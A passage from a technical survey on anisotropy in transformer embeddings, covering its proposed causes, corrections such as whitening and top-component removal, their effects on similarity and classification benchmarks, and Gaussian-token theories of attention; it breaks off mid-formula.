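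Godey and colleagues argue that the drift makes this possible by increasing the size of the scores. But large scores alone do not sharpen attention. With mean query q̄ and mean key k̄, a score splits into four parts:

⟨q, k⟩ = ⟨q̄, k̄⟩ + ⟨q − q̄, k̄⟩ + ⟨q̄, k − k̄⟩ + ⟨q − q̄, k − k̄⟩.

For a given query, the first two parts of the score are the same for every key, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights. Scores of 10 and 11 give the same weights as 0 and 1. The alignment of q̄ and k̄ therefore has no direct effect on attention. The third part does affect attention, because it raises the scores of particular keys for all queries. A long mean query can make every token attend to the same few tokens, as happens with attention sinks. The alignment of q̄ and k̄ matters only if keys vary along k̄, for instance because some are longer than others.

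A shared direction in the queries is also not evidence of one in the hidden states. The mean query is W_Q x̄ + b_Q, where x̄ is the mean input, W_Q a weight matrix and b_Q a learned bias, so the bias can give the queries a shared direction even if x̄ is zero. Godey and colleagues say they found correlations and did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

### Transformers with a weaker cone

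Machina and Mercer (2024) report in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models are isotropic, which would mean that self-attention does not always produce a cone. They find that training adjusts the final layer normalisation so that the embeddings become isotropic, and that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories predicted. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute Pythia's isotropy to its separate input and output tables.

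The final normalisation may reconcile this with the average cosine of around 0.8 that Schulte and Rügamer measured in Pythia-6.9B. Their figure excludes the final layer. The learned bias of a normalisation step can cancel a shared mean, and its gains can shrink coordinates with a large variance, so a model can have a cone in its intermediate layers and lose it at the output.

ELECTRA, a transformer trained to detect replaced tokens, is another exception. Godey's *How word frequency affects language models* describes a comparison in which ELECTRA was more isotropic than the other models and was the only one not trained to predict tokens from the whole vocabulary. So attention alone is not enough to produce a strong cone, and the training task appears to matter.

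### Transformers and state-space models

Transformers can be compared with state-space models such as Mamba, which process the same kind of text without attention. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (September 2026), Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran about 500,000 tokens of educational web text through two pairs of models, Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B. They compared the hidden states after each layer, not the running state that Mamba carries from token to token.

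Both transformers had a much larger top principal component and a lower IsoScore than their state-space counterparts. Pythia was far more anisotropic than Mamba, even though it is less anisotropic than many transformers. The models in each pair share a tokeniser, and all are trained to predict the next token, so a skewed vocabulary can't easily explain the difference.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the transformers' geometry as cone-like, but both scores are unaffected by the mean and detect only unequal variance. They therefore don't contradict Machina and Mercer if Pythia's final embeddings are centred. Massive activations could also explain some of the gap. The sample came from 1,500 texts, so first tokens would make up about 0.3 per cent of it, which is enough for a few enormous values to create a dominant component. Repeating the comparison without those tokens would show whether the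 remaining embeddings also differ.

The hybrid model Jamba2 has both attention and Mamba layers, trained together on the same data with the same optimiser. After each attention layer, the top component's share of the variance rose and the effective rank fell. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. This is the best evidence that attention contributes to unequal variance, but it comes from observing a finished model. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical networks with different numbers of attention layers.

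Pythia's checkpoints show that this inequality takes time to develop. By step 5,000, about 4 per cent of the way through training, tokens already had much the same nearest neighbours as in Mamba. The top component's share and IsoScore did not settle until about 25 per cent of the way through.

### Word frequencies and the spectrum

In running text, word frequencies alone make the variance unequal. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, assume that the k-th most common token has a frequency pₖ proportional to k^−α, a form of Zipf's law, and that each token has a fixed vector vₖ of length 1. Their covariance matrix, which they compute without subtracting the mean, is

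Σ = Σₖ pₖ vₖvₖᵀ.

If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, each vₖ would be an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is the token's frequency pₖ. Huang and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalues still follow the power law if the vectors are only nearly perpendicular. With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the vectors can't all be perpendicular, and the many rare tokens combine into an almost even background.

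We can estimate the size of the effect using 50,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, one per token, with the k-th most common token's frequency proportional to 1/k. The cloud is almost isotropic when every token counts equally, but weighting tokens by frequency lowers the participation ratio after centring to about 78. The average cosine under this weighting is only about 0.013, the probability that two random positions hold the same token.

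Frequency can therefore explain a large inequality in variance but almost none of the cone. This explanation also fits Hadfield's finding that the input vectors of BERT and a Qwen model are close to isotropic when drawn at random from the vocabulary. The calculation is only a rough guide for deeper layers, because it gives a token the same vector in every context and assumes there is no cone to begin with.

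Token frequency also correlates weakly with the leading singular directions of BERT's input table. Godey reports correlations of up to 0.25, which would explain only about 6 per cent of the variation along a direction, so frequency is at most a small part of what those directions represent.

### A feedback loop during learning

In April 2026, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, proposed that training amplifies inequalities that language already contains. They argue that syntax favours a representation with few dimensions, so that embeddings of related content lie near a curved surface. The argument then has three steps:

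1. Frequent tokens stay close to a central point on the surface.
2. Near that point, a curved surface looks flat. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the curve moves a point only 0.005 away from the tangent line, and a step of 0.01 moves it 0.00005. Nearly all variation is therefore along the surface.
3. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of input activations and output errors. Directions in which the inputs vary more receive larger updates, later layers come to rely on them, and the imbalance grows.

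To check the first step, they tracked each token's row in the input table across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. The correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller EuroBERT model and 0.1 in the larger one. Adam's larger relative steps for rare tokens could produce the same pattern. Movement during training is also different from variation in a token's embedding between contexts, which Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found to be greater for frequent tokens than for rare ones.

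For the third step, Bernas and colleagues examined ten models, using checkpoints from the first and last 30 per cent of training. They found the main directions of variation in the early activations and compared the size of the gradients along them with that along an equal number of perpendicular directions. In EuroBERT-610m's middle layer, the squared gradients were 21 times as large along the main directions early in training and 2.3 times as large late in training. They report that this ratio generally fell over time, although it rose from 66 to 337 in ModernCamemBERT's middle layer.

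High ratios largely follow from how gradients are computed. If the output errors were unrelated to the inputs, the squared gradient along any direction would be proportional to the variance of the inputs along it. The directions with the most variance would then have the largest gradients in any stretched cloud, whether or not the cloud lay near a curved surface or reflected syntax. The results are consistent with a feedback loop, but they do not favour the proposed geometry over others. Because the activations are centred first, the results concern unequal variance, not the shared mean.

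Training settings such as batch size and weight decay also affect the geometry. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches consistently gave a high effective rank and that lower weight decay substantially reduced it, but that neither consistently affected performance. Two published models may therefore differ in geometry because of their training settings rather than their architecture or data.

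### How the causes combine

Rare tokens and Adam explain the shared mean of the token table only in combination. The pushes on rare and common tokens cancel under SGD. Even with Adam, the pushes would almost cancel if all tokens were equally frequent, because Adam's divisors would be nearly equal. This combined explanation has the strongest support, since changing only the divisor removes most of the mean.

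The embedding table and the hidden states can also reinforce each other. Training pushes rare tokens in a common direction only if the hidden states have a nonzero mean. The resulting shift in the table adds a common vector to every input, and the test on an untrained layer suggests that attention layers preserve or slightly strengthen this vector. Hidden states in speech models can form a cone without a token table, so this feedback can't be the only source of the cone.

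The evidence linking attention to the cone and to unequal variance is still correlational. Altering the attention formula to suppress massive activations is a true intervention, but the published results cover extreme values and attention sinks, not average cosines. Measuring the hidden states of the existing Coupled Adam models would be a simple next step. If their average cosine fell along with that of the embedding table, much of the contextual cone would come from the optimiser. If it stayed high, attention or another part of the network would have to produce the cone.

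## Effects on similarity, classification and probing, and the corrections in use

The effect of a shared mean or unequal variance depends on how people use the embeddings. Search tools and similarity tests often compare raw vectors by cosine, which is sensitive to both. A trained classifier can compensate by adjusting its weights, so correcting the embeddings first helps it much less. Much of the disagreement over whether anisotropy is harmful comes from failing to distinguish these two uses.

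### How raw distances mislead

Suppose sentence embeddings have three uncorrelated coordinates. The first has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and reflects something unrelated to meaning, such as punctuation. The other two carry the meaning and each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sentences A = (14, 1, 1) and B = (4, 1, 1) have the same meaning, while C = (14, −1, −1) has the opposite meaning.

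| Version of the vectors | Cosine, A and B | Cosine, A and C | Distance, A to B | Distance, A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.972 | 0.980 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Mean subtracted | −0.84 | 0.78 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Each coordinate standardised | 0.14 | −0.33 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Mean subtracted, top component removed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2.8 |

The raw cosines are both close to 1 because of the shared mean, and they rank the wrong sentence first. Subtracting the mean spreads the cosines out but keeps the wrong order, because the first coordinate still has 16 times the variance of the others. Euclidean distance does not depend on the mean, but the first coordinate's larger variance causes the same problem. Standardising corrects the order for both measures, though it would make the results worse if the first coordinate carried the meaning and the other two were noise.

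Word frequency can distort real embeddings in a similar way. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found that cosines between BERT embeddings overstate or understate the similarity of two words relative to human judgements, depending on how common the words are in the training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found that the vectors for the 100 most common words in BERT's input table had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group. The common words' vectors also lay much closer to their nearest neighbours, so distances in the table partly reflect word frequency.

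### Corrections that shift and rescale

Centring, or subtracting the mean, restores only the first of the four Gaussian claims.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is how Timkey and van Schijndel reduced the influence of outlier dimensions on cosine similarity. It equalises the variance along the coordinate axes but not in every direction. For example, two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 still have a variance of 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other.

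Mu and Viswanath proposed removing top components for static embeddings. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, applied the method to contextual ones:

1. Subtract the mean from every embedding.
2. Compute the principal components of the result.
3. For each of the top few components, subtract the part of the embedding that lies along it.

The third step has to use the centred embedding. Bihani and Rayz's printed formula uses the original embedding, so it subtracts the mean along those components a second time. In the example above, this would give every vector a first coordinate of −10, and A and C would have a cosine of 0.96. With the centred embedding, the procedure gives a zero mean and reduces the largest inequalities in variance, but it leaves no variance in the removed directions.

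Rajaee and Pilehvar apply the same steps separately in each k-means cluster. This removes directions that dominate one cluster but not the whole cloud. It also discards the differences between cluster means, so it helps only if those differences are irrelevant to the task. In BERT, for example, two uses of a verb with the same tense but different meanings were originally closer together than two with the same meaning but different tenses. After the correction, the two with the same meaning were slightly closer.

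Whitening equalises the variance in all directions. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, write it as

x̃ = (x − m)UD^(−1/2),

where m is the mean, the columns of U are the principal components and D holds their variances. This restores the first two claims but not the other two, since the coin-flip square and the shared-scale cloud are already white.

Whitening also needs many more embeddings than dimensions. If N embeddings in d dimensions are linearly independent, which requires N ≤ d, whitening them in the directions they span gives every pair a cosine of exactly −1/(N − 1). For 500 such sentence embeddings in 768 dimensions, every cosine would be about −0.002, whatever the sentences mean. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) reports a related effect in training, where whitening the data can reduce or prevent generalisation.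 Even with enough data, dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies noise. One remedy is to keep only the leading components, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) does when it uses whitened embeddings to choose training examples.

### Flows, ranks and contrastive training

A normalising flow tries to restore all four claims at once. Li and colleagues trained an invertible network f to turn standard Gaussian vectors into BERT sentence embeddings, then ran it backwards, leaving BERT itself unchanged. For an embedding u, training maximises

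log p(f⁻¹(u)) + log |det ∂f⁻¹/∂u|,

where p is the standard Gaussian density. The first term favours mapping embeddings to places where the Gaussian is dense. The second stops the network from shrinking them all to the origin.

Mapping embeddings to a Gaussian distribution doesn't guarantee that nearby vectors have similar meanings, because many invertible maps produce the same distribution but place different sentences next to one another. Any benefit therefore depends on which map the network learns as well as on the resulting distribution.

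Rank correlation leaves the embeddings unchanged but compares them differently. It replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks and computes the correlation between the two lists of ranks. With 768 coordinates and no ties, a single coordinate can contribute at most 0.004 to the result, however large its value. When many coordinates have different means, unrelated vectors still look similar, because the same coordinates tend to rank high in all of them.

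Contrastive fine-tuning trains the model to raise the cosine between two texts with related meanings and lower the cosine between each text and the others in its training batch. Without the related pairs, the ideal outcome would be embeddings spread uniformly over a sphere. This distribution has zero mean and equal variance in every direction. In 768 dimensions, its coordinates are almost independent and have a kurtosis of 2.99, so apart from the vectors' fixed length, it is very close to N(0, I). The related pairs make the embeddings less uniform than this. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) adds a whitening step to training to make the spread more even.

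| Correction | Zero mean | Equal variance | Gaussian coordinates | Independent coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | yes | no | no | no |
| Standardising | yes | along the model's axes | no | no |
| Removing top components | yes | partly | no | no |
| Removing them per cluster | yes | partly | no | no |
| Whitening | yes | yes | no | uncorrelated only |
| Normalising flow | if the fit is good | if the fit is good | if the fit is good | if the fit is good |
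| Rank correlation | no | no | no | no |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | approximately | approximately | approximately | approximately |

None of these corrections makes the tokens of a text independent of one another.

### Gains on similarity tests

The strongest evidence for correcting embeddings comes from sentence-similarity tests, which usually contain pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The score is 100 times the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines between the paired sentences' embeddings. The table shows published scores averaged over the same seven datasets. The scores before correction differ partly because the teams used different layers.

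| Model | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Top components removed | 35.7 | 59.2 |
| GPT-2 | Top components removed per cluster | 35.7 | 61.8 |
| BERT-base | Top components removed | 56.4 | 63.9 |
| BERT-base | Top components removed per cluster | 56.4 | 65.9 |
| BERT-base | Whitening | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| BERT-base | Flow, fitted to other text | 63.7 | 65.4 |
| BERT-base | Flow, fitted to the tested datasets | 63.7 | 69.6 |
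| LaBSE | Whitening | 71.6 | 71.7 |

The flow did only slightly better than whitening, even when Li and colleagues fitted it to unlabelled sentences from the tested datasets. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting the mean and covariance, and little from making the embeddings Gaussian. Fitting the flow to other text reduced its average gain from 5.9 points to 1.7.

Whitening barely changed the average for LaBSE, a model already trained to place translations of a sentence close together. On SICK, one of the seven datasets, whitening lowered scores in all four models tested, by between 1.2 and 5.5 points, so the consistent improvement that Huang and colleagues describe holds only for the averages.

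The largest recent comparison, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), explains much of this variation. It tested 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, from small sentence models to 7-billion-parameter language models, using seven datasets that covered similarity, paraphrase and inference. Parupudi classed an encoder as anisotropic if its highest-variance coordinate accounted for more than 1 per cent of total variance.

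| | 9 anisotropic encoders | 10 well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with cosine | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| Average gain from the best alternative | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Change in cosine score after removing ten top components | +9.3 | −1.4 |

Choosing the best of 18 alternatives makes a large gain more likely, but rank correlation by itself gained 5.3 points on the anisotropic encoders. Euclidean distance was slightly worse than cosine. Removing ten random directions instead of the top ten reduced the alternatives' advantage by only a tenth, so the benefit of removing the top ten doesn't come merely from having ten fewer dimensions.

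Nine of the ten well-spread encoders, including the BGE models, had contrastive training. Two exceptions help to separate the effect of geometry from that of training. Other measures beat cosine on E5-Mistral, which is anisotropic despite contrastive training, but not on multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it. Two models are limited evidence, and the removed directions may contain several kinds of unwanted information.

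The gain from switching measures correlated more strongly with the share of variance in the top coordinate (0.95) than with the average cosine (0.69). Unequal variance therefore seems to matter more here than the shared mean. The first correlation depends partly on GPT-2, which has 41 per cent of its variance in one coordinate, but it is still 0.91 without that model.

### Does anisotropy itself do the harm?

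Even if a correction raises similarity scores, anisotropy may not have caused the low scores. Fuster Baggetto and Fresno argued in 2022 that anisotropy is not the root cause of low scores in BERT. They examined four biases in its embeddings, related to token frequency, word fragments, punctuation and capital letters. Removing these biases affected both the anisotropy and the similarity scores, but the biases did not fully explain either.

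*PromptBERT* (2022) makes a similar case with static embeddings. It represents a sentence by averaging its tokens' rows in the input embedding table, without running BERT's layers. Leaving out biased tokens, such as very frequent ones and word fragments, improved the similarity scores. The paper describes these biases as unrelated to anisotropy.

But the two explanations overlap. Bihani and Rayz found that the top two principal components of BERT and XLNet embeddings strongly reflect word frequency. Removing those components reduces both the unequal variance and the frequency bias, so the resulting gain is consistent with either explanation. The distinction may not matter in practice, but it matters for the claim that unequal variance is harmful in itself, because a dominant direction that carried useful information would be worth keeping.

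A linear classifier scores an embedding as ⟨w, x⟩ + b, and for any weights on the original embeddings there are weights on the whitened ones that give identical scores. Whitening can therefore change the result only by affecting which weights training finds. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) advises against it for classification and suggests that it helps similarity scores only in models without fine-tuning. Rajaee and Pilehvar found small gains on six classification tasks with a neural classifier on BERT embeddings. The average score rose from 61.2 to 62.1 after removing top components from all embeddings together, and to 63.2 after removing them separately for each cluster.

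Ding and colleagues tried to make models more isotropic during fine-tuning by penalising high cosine similarities, flattening the singular values of the output matrix, or using a normalising flow. Across BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, only 2 of 100 comparisons on language-understanding tasks showed a significant improvement, about as many as would be expected by chance. In German-to-English translation, flattening the singular values lowered the BLEU score from 22.8 to 16.3.

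This is good evidence that the methods don't help reliably, but weaker evidence that isotropy is harmful. The penalty on singular values made some models give the same answer to every question, so it may have disrupted training in general. The cosine penalty left the isotropy scores unchanged in translation and summarisation, so those tests provide little evidence about the effect of greater isotropy.

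Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, grouped documents by topic using BERT and RoBERTa embeddings. They tested 80 cases, combining the two models with two ways of using the layers, four versions of the vectors and five datasets. The correlations between isotropy and how well the groups matched the true topics were all between −0.15 and 0.07. Whitening improved the grouping, but UMAP, a nonlinear method that preserves local neighbourhoods, improved it more while making the vectors less isotropic.

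Part of this result follows from the methods. Standard k-means uses Euclidean distance, so a shared mean can't affect it, while the isotropy scores depend heavily on the mean. Pooling datasets of different difficulty also weakens any correlation. But Ait-Saada and Nadif found no relationship for cosine-based k-means either, and the UMAP result alone shows that good clusters don't require isotropy.

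*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) went further and deliberately made the variance more unequal. Rudman and Eickhoff added a version of IsoScore that works on small batches to the training loss, then fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks. Lowering isotropy improved 21 of the 27 results, left one unchanged and worsened five. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and came after a search over extra settings that the ordinary models didn't have. That search less easily explains their finding that scores tend to fall as isotropy rises.

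Rudman and Eickhoff also tested the cosine penalty. It moved the mean of the embeddings to zero but left IsoScore between 0.004 and 0.007, equivalent to a participation ratio of only about 4 to 6. Experiments with that penalty therefore test the shared mean and provide no evidence about equal variance.

Mickus and colleagues suggest why classification might favour unequal variance. The training objective of a linear classifier rewards moving each class's embeddings towards a single point. With only two classes, all the variance would then lie along one line. When they optimised embeddings directly for four classification tasks, clustering by label improved as IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. They measured only the training data and did not test whether tighter clusters improve classification of new texts. The argument applies to embeddings trained for one fixed set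 of labels, whereas a general-purpose encoder has to support many groupings of the same texts, and collapsing any one would lose information the others need.

### Classifiers and detectors that assume Gaussian classes

Some methods use the covariance directly, so they need no separate whitening step. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance Σ. For two classes whose means differ by θ, it scores an embedding x by θᵀΣ⁻¹x, which equals the inner product of θ and x after both are whitened. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses this score, under the name mass-mean probing, to separate true from false statements in LLaMA-2 models.

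The direction Σ⁻¹θ depends only on means and covariances. For a distribution of any shape, it maximizes the separation between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. Converting the score into a probability, however, depends on the shape. For example, if two equally common classes have means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1, the probability of the first class at x = 5 is 0.99995 for Gaussian classes and 0.94 for Laplace classes. Both models put the boundary at zero, but the Gaussian model's probabilities are far too extreme if the tails are heavier.

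The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input x is relative to a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Its square is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which equals the squared Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening. A detector typically computes the distance for every known class and flags the input if the smallest one is large. This method requires only means and covariances, but it doesn't always rank inputs well.

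Gaussian tails matter when choosing a threshold. In 768 dimensions, the squared distance of a Gaussian vector averages 768 with a standard deviation of 39, so a threshold of about 862 should flag 1 per cent of normal inputs. In the shared-scale cloud, which has the same mean and covariance, half the vectors have a squared distance near 1,152, so the detector would flag about 50 per cent of normal inputs. Setting the threshold from the distances of normal texts that the model hasn't seen avoids this problem.

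In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues modeled each class as a Gaussian to find which coordinates of BERT and fastText embeddings encode grammatical attributes such as number and tense. A Gaussian's distribution over any subset of coordinates is also Gaussian, with the matching entries of the mean and covariance, so they could fit one model and test many subsets without retraining. Across 36 languages, a few coordinates were enough to encode most attributes reliably, and the information was more concentrated in fastText than in BERT. The probe's estimate of information depends on the whole shape of each class, and a poor Gaussian fit would tend to make the estimate too low. The number of coordinates needed also depends on the choice of axes.

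Steering changes a model's output by changing its hidden states, for example to make toxic text less likely. Singh and colleagues derived an affine version in 2024 from optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. If the unwanted embeddings have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the desired ones have μ₂ and Σ₂, the map is

T(x) = μ₂ + A(x − μ₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2)(Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₂Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2).

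In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The map gives the embeddings the desired mean and covariance whatever their original shape, and it moves them less than any other affine map that does so. If both distributions are Gaussian, it also matches the whole target distribution, but otherwise it may not. For example, suppose the original values are exponential with mean 1 and the target is Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The steered values will have the right mean and standard deviation but will never fall below 3, although 16 per cent of the target distribution is below 3.

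### Should embeddings be isotropic Gaussian?

In 2025, Balestriero and LeCun argued that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian and proposed LeJEPA, a training method that pushes them towards one. It applies to networks that learn by predicting the embedding of one view of an input, such as a crop of an image, from another view of the same input. Most of their evidence comes from images.

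The argument assumes that the future tasks are unknown, that the total variance is fixed, and that someone will train a simple predictor on the finished embeddings. For a linear predictor fitted by least squares, the total error in the weights is proportional to Σ 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. Equal variances minimise this sum. In two dimensions, variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5. This step constrains only the covariance. A separate argument about nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors leads to the Gaussian shape, which minimises a measure of their average bias.

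The linear argument concerns errors in the weights, but a large weight error along a low-variance direction has little effect on the predictions, because the inputs barely vary there. With noise variance σ² and N examples, the average prediction error from estimating the weights is about σ²d/N, whatever the λᵢ are. Equal variance is more useful if the predictor penalises large weights, because the penalty suppresses low-variance directions, or if later inputs have a different covariance. Even then, unequal variance can help when the task depends mainly on the high-variance directions.

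LeJEPA trains embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution by projecting them onto random directions and comparing each projection with a one-dimensional Gaussian. If every possible projection is Gaussian, the full distribution is too, but checking a limited number of random directions is a much weaker test. For example, a 768-dimensional version of the coin-flip square, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of about 2.99 along a typical random direction, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The method can therefore enforce a zero mean and equal variance much more easily than Gaussian coordinates or independence.

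The premises fit general-purpose text encoders better than language models. People compare an encoder's outputs by cosine or train small classifiers on them, often for tasks its designers didn't anticipate. A language model has a known task, predicting tokens. Training adjusts its output layer and hidden states together, so the output layer can compensate for unequal variance. Word frequencies are also highly unequal, which gives common tokens more influence on the covariance. Isotropy could still help language models. Rudman and Eickhoff note that their results cover only fine-tuning. They suggest enforcing isotropy during pretraining, which would test the argument on language models more directly.

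## Theories of attention that assume Gaussian tokens

Many mathematical studies of attention replace the embeddings of a text with independent draws from a Gaussian. This is rarely meant as a description of real embeddings. *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics* (Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua, 2026) explains that theories of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input, use Gaussian inputs to isolate how attention works, not to describe realistic data. Whether a result carries over to real embeddings depends on which property of the Gaussian its proof uses.

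### What a Gaussian makes computable

Attention weights are exponentials of inner products, so their averages have a closed form if the tokens are Gaussian. Devoto and colleagues use this closed form to predict future attention.

Assuming Gaussian tokens also reduces a problem in hundreds of dimensions to a few numbers. If x is drawn from N(0, I), its projections onto several directions are jointly Gaussian, and their distribution depends only on the inner products between those directions. Other clouds lack this property. In the 768-dimensional coin-flip cloud, for example, the projection onto one axis takes only two values, while the projection onto the main diagonal is nearly Gaussian.

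Linear maps turn Gaussians into Gaussians, so multiplying by a weight matrix changes only the mean and covariance. Attention is generally nonlinear, but it becomes linear for infinitely many independent Gaussian tokens. A query x gives each token y the weight exp(⟨Ax, y⟩), where the score matrix A combines the query and key weights. If the tokens have distribution N(μ, Σ), this weighting shifts their mean to μ + ΣAx and leaves their covariance unchanged. With value matrix V, the attention output is V(μ + ΣAx), which is linear in x.

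This step requires the token distribution to be fully Gaussian. The table gives the attention output in one dimension for three token distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Here, t is the query multiplied by the score strength.

| t | Coin flip | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 0.89 | 1.4 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 3 | infinite |

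The three nearly agree when attention is weak. As it gets stronger, the output depends more on the tail, which the mean and covariance don't determine.

In 2025, Castin and colleagues used the linear formula to prove that a Gaussian cloud of tokens stays Gaussian as it passes through attention layers. Their model has infinitely many tokens and treats depth as continuous time. Alcalde and colleagues extend the result to networks that also have affine feed-forward layers, which apply a linear map and add a constant. In 768 dimensions, the 768 entries of the mean and the 295,296 distinct entries of the covariance matrix then describe the whole cloud.

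The resulting equations can behave very differently from a real network. In one dimension with attention alone, the variance s changes at the rate 2VAs². If VA = 1 and s starts at 1, then s = 1/(1 − 2t) at time t, which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. The model leaves out normalisation, which would keep the inputs to each layer bounded.

Real feed-forward layers are not affine. For ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, Alcalde and colleagues can bound the distance from the Gaussian solution only for a short time, and only if the initial variance is small enough relative to the score matrix. When they fed Gaussian inputs to pretrained transformers, the hidden states stayed close to Gaussian through the early and middle layers. This is evidence that those layers roughly preserve a Gaussian shape, but it doesn't show that embeddings of real text are Gaussian, because real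 inputs come from a finite table of token vectors.

### Finding the one token that matters

*Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which one token determines the answer, much as a single adjective can decide whether a review is positive. Each input has L independent tokens in d dimensions. All but one come from N(0, I). The relevant token, at a random hidden position, comes from N(√(d/2)·k\*, γ²I), and the answer is its inner product with v\*, plus noise. Here k\* and v\* are unknown, perpendicular unit vectors. A model has to learn k\* to find the relevant token and v\* to compute the answer from it. With γ² = 1/2, all tokens have the same average squared length, so a model can't identify the relevant one by its length.

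Their predictor is a simplified attention layer,

Σ erf(λ⟨xᵢ, k⟩)·⟨xᵢ, v⟩,

where k and v are learned and erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They use erf instead of softmax because softmax makes each token's weight depend on all the others. For a standard Gaussian g, the average of erf(a + bg) is erf(a/√(1 + 2b²)), and this formula makes the error computable. Gaussian projections then reduce the error to a function of five inner products among k, v, k\* and v\*.

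Marion and colleagues prove that the predictor approaches the lowest possible error when it has the right directions, and that gradient descent can find them. Linear regression on the whole sequence does no better than always predicting zero, because the relevant position changes from one sequence to the next.

For d = 768, the relevant token's projection onto k\* averages 19.6, while the other tokens' projections have a standard deviation of 1. With such a wide gap, moderately heavier tails would make little difference. A shared mean could do more harm, because if every token had a large component along k\*, erf would give them all weights near 1. Softmax would be unaffected, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its weights.

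Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, 2025) analyse softmax itself and allow the number of tokens to vary. They prove that softmax attains the best possible error in two versions of the task. In both, the probability that token i is relevant, given all the tokens, is proportional to exp(cχᵢ), where χᵢ is the token's projection onto the hidden direction and c is a constant. Dividing by the sum over tokens gives the softmax weights, and the best prediction is the average of the candidate answers, weighted this way.

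The two versions depend on the Gaussian assumption to different degrees. In one, the relevant token's distribution is shifted along the hidden direction. The ratio of the shifted Gaussian density to the original is the exponential of a linear function of χᵢ, which is the form needed for softmax to be optimal. For a Laplace distribution, the logarithm of this ratio would stop growing once χᵢ exceeded the shift, so softmax would give too much weight to extreme tokens. In the other version, all tokens come from the same Gaussian, and one is then chosen with probability proportional to exp(νχᵢ). This selection rule makes softmax optimal whatever the tokens' distribution, even if they are dependent.

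Linear attention, which replaces the exponential weights with 1 + χᵢ, does worse than softmax. As ν grows, the relevant token becomes the one with the largest projection. Softmax then has an error of 0, while linear attention has an error of 1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L, where f(L) is the average maximum of L standard Gaussian values. This formula depends on the Gaussian shape. It gives an error of 0.66 for 10 tokens, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

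Part of softmax's advantage comes from dividing by the sum of the weights. If the tokens don't indicate which one is relevant and the sequence length L is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the error is 0.39 for softmax and 0.5 for linear attention. If L is always 2, both have an error of 0.5.

Marion and colleagues acknowledge that their task uses inputs of fixed length, with independent tokens of which only one is relevant. Duranthon and colleagues allow the length to vary, but their attention layer has no learnable query. Their results for finite training sets rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though the predicted errors closely matched their simulations. With limited data, softmax was no longer optimal, but it still beat linear attention in every setting they tested.

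### Random weights and orthonormal tokens

Another group of results makes the weights Gaussian instead of the tokens. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, study the singular values of the attention matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. They draw the query and key weights from a Gaussian, as in a network before training, and write the scores as βS, where S has entries with variance 1 and β sets the strength of attention. One singular value of the attention matrix approaches 1. After rescaling, the others have the same limiting distribution as those of

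(βS + √(e^(β²) − 1 − β²)·W)/√ℓ,

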